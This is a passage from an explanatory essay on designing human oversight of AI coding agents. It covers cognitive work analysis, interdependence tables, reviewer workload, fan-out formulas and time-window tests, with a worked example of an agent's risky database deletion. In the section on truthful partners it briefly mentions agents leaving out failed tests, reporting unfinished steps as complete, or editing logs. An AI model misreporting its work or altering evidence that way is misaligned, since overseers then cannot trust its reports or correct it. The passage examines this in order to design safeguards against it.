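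For the proposed deletion, someone or something has to establish whether the command will reach the live database or the test copy, how many records it will remove and what else depends on them. The next steps are to weigh the faster page against losing the records, and then to allow, change or refuse the command. An approval button helps only with the final decision. The work also changes during an outage, when restoring service is more urgent and the engineer has less time to look things up.

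Strategies analysis sets out the different ways of doing the same task. Rasmussen's technicians could recognise a fault from a familiar pattern of readings. They could also suppose a particular fault, work out what readings it would produce and compare those with the real ones, but they tended to avoid this because it took so much effort. The engineer can likewise recognise "another clean-up" in two seconds, or work out what the command would do and try it on the test copy. Fifteen minutes an hour is enough to check only 20 of the 120 actions properly, so most will get a two-second look or none.

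Analysts include strategies that nobody uses now, since better tools might make them practical. For example, software could run every deletion on the test copy first and show how many records would disappear from each table. An engineer who expected to lose some old accounts would probably stop after seeing that the deletion would also remove 4,000 invoices.

Social organisation and cooperation analysis considers who could do each part, whether people or machines. Naikar lists six criteria from Rasmussen and Vicente:

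- who is competent to do it
- who has the information or the means to act
- how to keep coordination to a minimum
- how to share the workload
- what safety and reliability require
- what regulations require

In the example, the database administrator knows about the automatic deletion of invoices but never sees the prompts. The accountant knows that the company must keep the invoices but could not read the command. The engineer sees every prompt but may know neither fact. A permission setting could block all deletions of customers without anyone needing to know anything at the time. An interdependence table can then rate all four candidates.

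### Skill, rules and knowledge

Worker competencies analysis identifies the capacities needed to meet the combined demands from the other phases. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* calls these "actor competencies" instead, because machines need capacities too. The usual tool is Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour.

Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like walking or steering a car. In rule-based behaviour a familiar sign prompts a set response, as when a driver stops at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how things work, such as estimating the journey time to an unfamiliar place from the distance and the traffic. It is slower and more tiring than the other two.

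The engineer's work includes all three. Scrolling through a familiar kind of change and clicking soon become skills. "Refuse any command that contains a password" is a rule. Judging whether to delete inactive accounts takes knowledge. But the prompt looks just like the ones for earlier, harmless clean-ups, so an engineer in a hurry will probably apply the rule that clean-ups are fine.

A designer can sometimes turn a problem that requires knowledge into one that requires only following a rule. If the prompt shows a red warning whenever a command would remove invoices, the engineer no longer has to remember how the database works. This works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. For other dangers, the engineer needs to understand the database, have time to apply that understanding, and see some sign that it is needed.

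### Task analysis, FRAM and STPA

Most designers who analyse a job use a simpler method than cognitive work analysis. Hierarchical task analysis, the most popular method in human factors, breaks a goal into smaller goals and operations, with plans that state when to do each. It is much easier to explain to a manager, and it is the better choice when the steps are known and stable and the designer wants to write a procedure, plan training or add up how long the work takes.

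A task analysis can include more detail than the three-step list above. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, build on the method to design jobs that people will do alongside AI. In a table, they list the knowledge each subtask requires and how people acquire it. They then add possible AI functions and rate the remaining human job as low, medium or high on how well it keeps that knowledge in use and lets people continue learning.

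Their example is a fictitious heating and ventilation company that wants help with preparing quotations. If AI analysed all the project data, the staff would lose the background they need to check its conclusions and would stop learning what they need to plan a system. In the resulting design, people analyse the data and propose systems, and the AI gives evidence for and against their proposals. If the engineer's task list had included a column for knowledge, someone might well have written "how the database handles deletions" in it. The abstraction hierarchy makes this more likely, because the analyst has to describe the database even where no current task mentions it.

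Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) addresses a different concern, that several ordinary variations will combine to cause an accident. The analyst identifies the functions in the work, how each one varies, and how the variations affect one another, then decides how to manage them. Suppose the nightly backup sometimes fails, the agents' summaries are sometimes vague, and the engineer checks faster before lunch. The company can tolerate each of these alone, but together they could lead to a hasty approval on a day when there is no recent backup. FRAM is the better choice when the designer already knows the parts of the job and wants to learn how they interact when several of them vary at once.

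Cognitive work analysis can also include questions about how well people and machines work together. In *Interdependency Analysis for Collaborative Robot Applications Through FRAM Analysis*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and Patriarca (2021) planned to apply its first three steps to robots that come into physical contact with people. They would examine whether each party can see, anticipate and influence what the other does, but they had no results yet.

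Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that an organisation wants to prevent. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then works out how each control action could lead to a loss. The engineer might approve a deletion that destroys invoices, fail to press stop when an agent is working on the wrong database, or press it too late to prevent the damage. Stopping an agent halfway through a change could also leave half the records in the old format and half in the new. The analyst then looks for causes, and could discover this way too that the engineer does not know about the invoices.

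STPA is the better choice when the serious losses are few and already clear, as they are for anyone worried mainly about the production database. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared it with FRAM and two other methods on a hypothetical job. Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA found the largest share of the risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst applied each method, so the result may partly reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

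Cognitive work analysis is most worthwhile when the role is new, the agents' commands are varied and the overseer must judge cases that nobody listed in advance. A designer can also combine the methods, for instance by drawing a small abstraction hierarchy and then applying STPA to the commands that can destroy data.

### Cost, differences between analysts and thin validation

Cognitive work analysis has a reputation for being slow. *One Work Analysis, Two Domains* (Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen, 2013) notes that describing a work domain can take extensive interviews, document review and observation, and explores whether one analysis could serve two fields. Few published applications document all five phases. Naikar concedes that the method is hard to learn and to do well.

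*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* calls the effort a "sticking point" and suggests a coarser analysis. After their detailed work on teams for military aircraft, the researchers thought the final design had depended more on a broad picture of the work than on the details. They admit they cannot be sure, because working through the details may have given them that picture. They also suggest treating a whole team as one actor where that makes sense. The engineer's company can reduce the effort further by using the same hierarchy for every engineer who oversees agents on the same database.

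Two analysts may also describe the same work differently. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compares models of two similar naval combat vessels and reports that the models were alike in scope and content. *Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models*, on military command and control, also found similarities, but the models differed in more than their level of detail. The modellers made different choices about how to treat sensors, how far to integrate the model and how to represent some of the abstract constraints.

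The choice about sensors matters a lot for AI agents because the engineer learns what an agent has done largely from the agent's own summary. An analyst who treats that summary as a reliable sensor reading will not list the ability to spot errors in it among the capacities the engineer needs.

Defenders have responded with better guidance. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) sets out a method for the first phase and illustrates it with an ordinary home. Naikar later turned the steps into a set of questions to consider in any order, because experienced analysts do not follow a fixed sequence. Ham (2018) proposed key questions and keywords for building an abstraction hierarchy more systematically. A company can also have two people draw the hierarchy separately and then discuss every entry that only one of them included.

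The evidence that the method works is uneven. The best evidence is for ecological interface design, in which designers use the abstraction hierarchy to decide what a display should show. Naikar's review of controlled experiments found that people generally did better with such displays on complex or unusual tasks and no worse on routine ones. The benefit remained when both the new and existing displays showed only text and numbers, so it did not come from better graphics alone. Performance also improved as experimenters added information from the higher levels of the hierarchy. These results are encouraging for using the hierarchy to find out what an overseer needs to know. However, outside industrial process control there were only one or two experiments for each kind of system, and they tested displays, not the whole method.

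The evidence for other uses is weaker. Naikar and colleagues used the method to design the crew for an Australian early-warning aircraft. The air force adopted the design, and the defence department changed the aircraft's specifications to suit it before signing the contract. Neither the aircraft nor a simulator existed yet, so Naikar could not test the crew or compare it with one designed by another method. Naikar instead judged the work by whether it influenced the project and contributed something that standard techniques could not. It met both criteria, but a mistaken analysis could have met them too.

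The alternatives to cognitive work analysis have similar problems. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, observed that FRAM was widely used but lacked formal testing, and Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, describes the same lack of testing across similar methods. A designer therefore has no strong reason to choose an alternative over cognitive work analysis, but should check each capacity the analysis identifies against the actual overseer.

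### Recent use on AI systems

In 2023, *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated cognitive work analysis on the kind of system it proposed, in which people and AI redistribute work between them as circumstances change. Researchers have since applied the method to AI more modestly. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) uses Rasmussen's framework to study how children interact with conversational agents, covering the setting, the rules of the activity, and the child's skills and understanding.

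Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) come closer to the oversight of agents in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*. They analyse a road management team in which people work with an AI agent that produces a maintenance schedule. They argue that responsibility for the outcome cannot rest with the AI, so the organisation has to design human oversight into the wider system. Their abstraction hierarchy places the AI at the level of functions, above the tools at the bottom, and its work there affects the values that the system serves. Similarly, a coding agent affects the values its system serves when it gives up complete records to make a page faster.

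Their analysis also shows that bringing in the AI creates work for people. The traffic managers' job might grow to include maintenance scheduling, or the highway engineers might need a new role to work with the AI and confirm its schedule. Either change could require more coordination with everyone else. Before relying on the engineers' confirmation, the company would have to find out whether they could recognise a bad schedule.

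## Setting up an interdependence table

The engineer, the database administrator and the accountant each have only part of what it takes to save the invoices from the agent's deletion command. An interdependence table shows such gaps by listing, for each capacity a job requires, who has it, who lacks it and who could supply what is missing.

Johnson and colleagues introduced the table as part of a method for designing robots that work with people. They thought most teamwork advice, such as having clear roles and communicating well, gave engineers too little to build from, so they wanted a method that would produce specific requirements for software and displays.

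### Filling in the table

The designer begins with an ordinary task analysis, then lists beside each subtask the capacities it requires, such as knowing a fact, sensing an object, making a decision or carrying out a movement. A subtask may require several capacities.

The next columns set out alternative ways of dividing the roles. Each alternative names a performer, who would do the subtask, and one or more supporters, who might help. For a person and a robot there are at least two alternatives, since either could perform while the other supports. The designer includes both, even if one seems obvious, and then rates every party with one of four colours. The colours mean different things in the two kinds of column:

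| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | can do it | could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | can do it, but not with perfect reliability | could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | has some of the capacity, but not enough | must help, or the work cannot be done |
| Red | has none of the capacity | cannot help |

A robot that can navigate an office on its own is green as a performer. It is yellow if it sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug, orange if it can lift 50 pounds but the load is heavier, and red if it cannot open a door. A person who helps with the heavy load is orange as a supporter, because the robot cannot lift it alone. A robot that works out the shortest route for a person is green as a supporter, because the person would have got there anyway.

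Green is the best rating for a performer, but for a supporter it marks help the team could easily do without, so anyone who reads the whole table as a set of traffic lights will misread the supporter ratings. For supporters, orange marks required (hard) interdependence, while yellow and green mark opportunistic (soft) interdependence.

After colouring the table, the designer looks for performers who lack a capacity that somebody else can supply, and for unreliable performers whose errors somebody else could catch. The designer also looks for rows where two parties have overlapping abilities, because they may do better together. If the performer is not green and every supporter is red, nobody can help, so the designer has to improve the performer or change the job.

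### From colours to requirements

The colours show only where help is possible. For the parties to actually help each other, the designer has to specify what each must be able to see about the other's situation (observability), predict about its actions (predictability) and influence in its behaviour (directability).

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 doctoral thesis by Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person looking at the obstacle could often tell. For the person to help, the robot had to ask before driving on, the person had to see the obstacle, and the answer had to change what the robot did. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

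Fong's question looks a lot like an approval prompt, but it included a picture of the obstacle. An approval prompt that shows only a command and the agent's summary is more like a question in which the robot describes the rocks in words.

The requirements apply in both directions. For example, if the agents could tell that the engineer was in a meeting, they could hold back their riskier requests. A designer should aim to give the people and machines enough information to support the chosen relationships, rather than as much as possible, because too much can be as harmful as too little. Several designs will usually meet this standard, and choosing among them will probably remain, in the paper's words, "more of an art than a science".

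The designer then has to revisit the table, because any remedy can create new dependencies, as the guide dog did. Fong's robot could now get help from a person, but that person had to carry the handheld computer and answer it promptly.

### Picking up a hose

Several of the paper's authors used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and pick up a hose and connect it to a tap. The operator saw only what the team's own display showed, and the organisers delayed all communication by at least 500 milliseconds.

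The table led the team to a different design choice for almost every capacity needed to pick up the hose. The operator could recognise the hose easily, so the team did not spend time writing recognition software that would have been less reliable. But the operator could do little to help the robot balance, because half a second is too long to wait for advice when the robot is tipping over. The team therefore put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable. Neither the operator nor the robot could always place the hand correctly for the grasp, so the team let either of them try.

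Leaving recognition to the operator created a new dependency, because the robot now needed the operator to show it where the hose was. The team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag onto the real one in the video. As the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, and the operator could see the error and drag it back. Operators made 34 of these corrections over the five hose runs.

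In the most instructive episode, the team recorded the movements for grasping and lifting the hose and had the robot replay them automatically. The replay kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The team then made the replay pause at each step and show what would come next, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could still only abandon the whole sequence. The replay became useful once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

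Many approval prompts resemble the middle version. They show the next step and let the engineer refuse it, but offer no easy way to change it.

### What the competition result can show

The team won with 52 points out of a possible 60, against 39 for the runner-up. The margin is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the method helped, because the teams had different people, software and strategies, and the winners never competed without the method. Several of the winners also wrote the paper that recommends it. They concede that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method, and claim only that it offers a repeatable procedure and a reasonable way to judge the results.

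A team's score is also a poor measure of how well its members worked together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired people with AI agents in a cooking game. In some kitchens, one player could make the soup alone. They counted how often one player's action set up a later action by the other that helped finish the job. High-scoring teams often cooperated little in this way, and a person could make up for an AI partner that contributed almost nothing.

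The details of the hose runs are more informative than the score. The operators ran 50 recorded sequences and did not intervene in half of them. In each run they paused a sequence about nine times to check it and corrected about seven actions. Eight sequences still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. These corrections show that the operators contributed, and the earlier trouble with automatic replay suggests that their contribution mattered, but the runs do not show that another design method would have done worse.

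It also doesn't show that the engineer can do the same. The operator had one robot and up to 30 minutes for each attempt, while the engineer has four agents and a couple of seconds for most prompts.

### Making the check the task

Using the table for human oversight requires some changes, which are not part of Johnson and colleagues' method and which nobody has tested. The main change is to who is listed as the performer. A designer who followed the original method closely might list "repair the slow page" as the task, with the agent as performer and the engineer as supporter. The engineer's cell would probably be yellow, because having a second person check the repair could make it more reliable. But that row would list the capacities needed to repair a page, and the table might never list what the engineer needs in order to check the repair.

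In the adapted table, the task is checking and the performer is the engineer. The agent becomes a possible supporter, along with the database administrator, the accountant and any software that could help. Each row lists a capacity that checking requires.

Published accounts of effective oversight suggest what those rows should be. Langer and colleagues adopted four conditions (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions) from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a broken stop button gives no causal power, epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge, self-control includes staying attentive, and an overseer who wants to reduce the risk has fitting intentions.

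Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that an effective overseer is a responsible one who also has the right intentions. On this view, an engineer who could not have known about the invoices is not morally responsible for losing them, even though the log records the engineer's approval. Saying that the engineer should have asked assumes something in the prompt gave a reason to.

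In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break the conditions into more practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer is able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and whether a suitable action is feasible in the time and circumstances. They also provide a template for documenting an oversight role, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that responsibility would be divided too vaguely between two overseers. The trials showed that people could fill in the template usefully, but did not measure whether the oversight it described caught errors.

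Neither paper lists the six capacities below, but each capacity follows from their conditions. The last column is another addition.

| Capacity | Conditions it comes from | When a good rating might stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an action needs scrutiny | detection, self-control | after hours of harmless prompts |
| Know the state of the system | available information, epistemic access | after agents make changes that the engineer has not looked at |
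| Judge what the action will do | interpretation, epistemic access | after months without working on the database directly |
| Obtain evidence that would expose a fault | available information | when the test copy no longer matches the live database |
| Stop the action in time | causal power, ability to act, feasibility | when an agent gains permission to act without waiting |
| Repair the damage | causal power, feasibility | when the nightly backup fails |

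Obtaining evidence needs its own row because the information that would expose a fault is often not on the screen, and the overseer has to know what to look for. Participants in the small study of silent defects ran many tests, but not the ones that would have revealed the problem. Repair also needs its own row because Sterz and colleagues count reversing a bad decision as part of oversight, and an engineer who can stop an agent may still be unable to restore what it has deleted.

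Self-control has no row of its own because when attention fails, the engineer may notice less, judge worse and react too late. The last column is partly for recording these effects in each row where they matter. Johnson and colleagues expected ratings to change as a design develops. For instance, their operator could not see the hose until the team built a video display. But an overseer's rating can also fall while the design stays the same, and nobody has a reason to reopen the table when that happens.

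The adapted ratings also cover access and authority. An engineer who knows which command to stop but lacks permission to stop it is rated red in that row.

### One command, two possible checkers

Two of the six rows, rated for the proposed deletion, show how the table works. The ratings are invented and compare having the engineer check the command with having the administrator check it.

| Capacity | Engineer performs | Administrator supports | Administrator performs | Engineer supports |
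|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the deletion needs scrutiny | yellow | red | red | orange |
| Judge what the deletion will do | orange | orange | green | green |

The yellow means the engineer sees every prompt but only glances at most of them. The orange below it means the engineer can read the command but does not know enough about the database to foresee its effects, so the administrator must help. If the administrator performs the check, they can judge the effects, and the engineer can save some time by explaining what the agent is trying to do. But the administrator never sees the prompts and relies entirely on the engineer to pass them on.

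The obvious remedy, having the engineer forward risky deletions to the administrator, creates a new dependency, much as the guide dog did, because the engineer has to recognise which deletions are risky. The engineer lacks that knowledge and would probably approve this one as another routine clean-up.

Having software forward every deletion on the live database to the administrator would be safer. Then nobody has to recognise the risky ones, but the software must catch every kind of command that deletes records, and the administrator must be at work to answer. Both conditions are much easier to check than whether an engineer in a hurry will become suspicious.

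The designer can now write the requirements. The administrator must see how many records the command would remove from each table, including the invoices. The agent must always wait for the administrator's answer. The administrator must be able to refuse the command or narrow it, perhaps to accounts that have no invoices.

Some rows may have no good remedy. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that these systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them. If nobody can stop a type of action in time, it is sensible to deny agents permission to take it.

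### Willingness and outside factors

An overseer may be able to stop an agent and still not do it. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) extends the table to cover this. For every task, the designer asks whether the person alone, the machine alone and the two together can do it, whether they will do it, and whether outside factors allow it. Each answer is a tick or a cross, and a single cross rules that option out.

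In one example, a person and a robot are making fries. The robot has the skill to chop potatoes but is not allowed to hold a knife, so the person has to chop. The person doesn't know how to fry and doesn't want to for fear of burns, so the robot has to fry. The person will peel potatoes, but only with the robot's help. Willingness therefore depends on the task and the role, not just the person.

This is useful for oversight because the six capacities leave out fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also oversee the fairness of the AI system that ranks them. These duties can conflict, as can the engineer's, because refusing the agent's command leaves the page slow. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people may avoid overriding a system if they must then write a report justifying the override. An engineer who must fill in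 a form to refuse a command, but can approve it with one click, has a reason to approve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a study based on design workshops, adds that a more motivating and satisfying job could make good intentions more likely, though it could not prevent bad ones.

The 2025 workshop study also links identifying with the role to seeing one's contribution as meaningful, which is hard for someone who mostly approves requests.

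The evaluation of the extended table was small. Four researchers tried an early version in pairs and found its 24 cells per task overwhelming, so Centeio Jorge and colleagues shortened it. Two firefighters and three researchers then used the shorter version to plan a search of a burning building with a robot. They agreed on a completed table, and four of the five said it would help with planning. But they struggled to define the roles and subtasks. For example, it was unclear whether a firefighter steering the robot by remote control was performing the movement, supporting it or sharing it. Nobody measured whether the table led to a better search.

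The shorter version also has drawbacks for oversight. Designers no longer rate support separately, but infer it from whether the two parties can do the task together. They also give the same tick to an engineer who always notices a dangerous command and one who usually does. They could instead keep the four colours and add a short note wherever willingness or permission is in doubt.

### Ratings are judgements

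The method gives the designer no way to check whether a rating is correct. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that their version assumes full knowledge of everyone involved and has no way to show how certain a rating is. The original colours don't show certainty either, so a green cell looks the same whether it is based on a month of tests or on the engineer's claim that they would spot the problem.

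Yellow also covers a very wide range of reliability. The engineer receives about 3.6 dangerous actions a week. An engineer who catches nine in ten of them misses about one every three weeks, while one who catches half misses nearly two a week. A company might accept the first miss rate but would be reckless to accept the second, yet both engineers are rated yellow.

The people who fill in the table may also have reasons to rate too favourably. A manager who has already promised that a human will review every change won't want to see red in the engineer's column, and the engineer probably won't either. Two people can rate the role separately and discuss their differences, but they may share a mistaken belief. It is safer to leave a cell blank until there is evidence for a rating, and then to write the evidence and its date beside the colour. A table full of blanks is less satisfying to present,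 but it shows what the company still has to find out.

### A partner that reports truthfully

The method was made for partners who share a goal and describe their own situation accurately. Fong's robot had to recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help. If it had been confident but wrong about the rocks, it would have driven on without asking, and the person with the handheld computer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

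A coding agent can fail in the same way without any intention to deceive. The agent that proposes to delete inactive accounts may describe its command as accurately as it can but have no information about the invoices. Other agents might leave out a failed test or report an unfinished step as complete. If the designer rates the agent as a helpful supporter because it writes clear summaries, the table will overstate how much support the engineer has for the check, and the error will be largest when the agent is most wrong.

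The virtual hose's position depended on the robot's own estimate, which was often slightly off, but the operator could see the mistake because the real hose was visible in the video. The engineer likewise needs something to compare with the agent's account, such as a count of affected records that comes directly from the database. In the adapted table, the agent's own summary should therefore never improve the rating for obtaining evidence that would expose a fault. The designer should also check whether the agent can alter the other source, because a log is poor evidence against an agent that has permission to edit it.

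## Checking whether a person can keep up with speed and volume

Some ratings in an interdependence table depend on how fast a person can read, think and act. A designer can check these with a stopwatch and simple arithmetic before the job starts. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people solve complex problems one at a time, so when two arrive together, one has to wait. Monitoring beyond a certain speed is therefore a capacity people never had, and practice will not give it to them.

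### The workload test

For the workload test, the designer multiplies the number of actions that need checking each hour by the time a proper check takes, then compares the result with the time the overseer has. The engineer's four agents submit 120 actions an hour, and each takes 45 seconds to check properly. Checking them all would take 90 minutes, but the engineer has only 15 minutes each hour. That is enough to check one action in six properly or to spend 7.5 seconds on each.

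Suppose the engineer reviews one in six actions, chosen at random, catches every dangerous one among them, and approves the rest unread. Of the 3.6 dangerous actions in an average week, three get through.

The engineer could not keep up even with no other work. A full hour is enough for only 80 checks, and nobody can work at full capacity all day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If the engineer were busy 70 percent of the time, they could make 56 checks an hour, so the company would need more than two engineers who did nothing else.

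Both inputs are easy to get wrong. An hourly average hides the busiest hour, when all four agents may finish planning and start to act together. The approval log is a poor guide to how long a check takes, because it records only how long the engineer took to click. It is better to time someone working out what each of several real commands would do.

If the agents have to wait for approval, an engineer who checks every command properly causes only delay. But a company that bought four agents to get more done will notice the delay long before it notices a careless approval.

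### What reviewers did when the volume rose

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

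The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

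The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three pull requests a month, as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, since good code needs no comment. Three commented reviews a month is also far below what a person can do, so the figures measure how much effort people put into reviewing, not the most they could manage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that reversals leave out defects nobody has found. A steady average is not very reassuring to an overseer worried about one action in 1,000, because a few disastrous changes would barely affect it.

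The company was unusually keen on AI, but other data show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024, even on code with no trace of AI. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged changes made by a person with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Among these changes, those from contributors who owned little of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members.

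Companies often respond by giving reviewers AI tools as well. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that these tools remove the difficulty, although overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to adopt them.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers asked a similar question about people who operate several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably while its operator ignores it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it going again:

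fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra one is the robot that the operator is dealing with while the others run.

Each of the engineer's agents submits an action every 120 seconds. Checking it takes 45 seconds, leaving 75 seconds of neglect time. If the engineer does nothing but check, fan-out is therefore 75 ÷ 45 + 1, or 2.67 agents. If only a quarter of each hour is available for checking, fan-out falls to 0.67, so the engineer cannot properly supervise even one agent. The engineer's four agents are six times that number, which agrees with the workload test. The adjustment for part-time attention is essential because the formula alone never gives an answer below one.

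Cummings and Mitchell argued that the formula is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. A machine that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agents' actions wait an average of 30 seconds before the engineer turns to them, fan-out at full attention drops from 2.67 to 2.

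Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people, most of them in the military or training for it, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The software's help ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 percent even with the system that needed only a veto, and by up to 67 percent with the other software. Most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, happened because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention.

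One version of the software recommended ways to smooth out busy periods. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an overseer with fewer decisions to make will notice the ones that remain.

Supervising more machines also makes each interaction longer. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If the designer timed the engineer's 45-second check with only one agent running, it will probably take longer with four.

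Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots kept going with no user present, but the figures were much too high. Real users stepped in earlier because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich observe that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but the robot then gets less done. That tradeoff is bad in a race but may be worthwhile for an agent with access to customer records.

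The simple robot stopped when it hit a rock, so the operator could see that it needed help, but a coding agent that is deleting the wrong accounts keeps working. For oversight, neglect time should therefore end when the agent could first do serious harm, even if it is still making good progress on its task.

This makes it easy to misread field data on how long agents run. The median Claude Code turn, meaning the agent's work between a user's message and its reply, lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Latent Space. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, one turn in 1,000 lasted 55 minutes or more. Neither number measures how long anyone could safely have ignored the agent. An engineer who plans around the median will also be unprepared for the occasional turn that leaves nearly an hour of the agent's work to check.

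Anthropic's report, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. In *SWE-chat*, users objected to what the agent had done after about 46 percent of prompts. The datasets differ, but together they suggest that people correct an agent more often after a turn than during it. Whether a correction after the turn is soon enough depends on what the agent did.

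### The time-window test

An overseer may have enough time in the hour and still be too late for a particular action. The time-window test compares how long it takes for harm to become irreversible with how long the overseer needs to prevent it. The overseer is in time only if:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the engineer glances at the agents every ten minutes, needs 45 seconds to understand an action and decide what to do, and then five seconds to stop it. With an alert, the engineer would notice the action in five seconds. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

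| What the agent does | Harm is irreversible after | Engineer needs up to | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletes live customer records without asking | no time at all | 10 min 50 s | no |
| sends an alert, then deletes them after a 30-second countdown | 30 s | 55 s | no |
| merges faulty code that goes live an hour later | 60 min | 10 min 50 s | yes |
| asks to delete the records and waits for an answer | no limit while it waits | any length of time | yes |

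The countdown gives the engineer less time than a proper check takes, even though it looks like a safeguard. The third row passes only while the engineer keeps watching. If the agent merges the code just as the engineer goes into a one-hour meeting, the engineer comes back too late. A designer should therefore use the longest times likely in ordinary work, since an average includes many cases where the engineer happened to be watching.

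### The response that Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a design relies on people responding quickly and nobody has tested that response under realistic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

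Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. That procedure included turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions. Partly because of them, Boeing classed the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

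Pilots also faced the failure in a simulator, but Boeing reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time.

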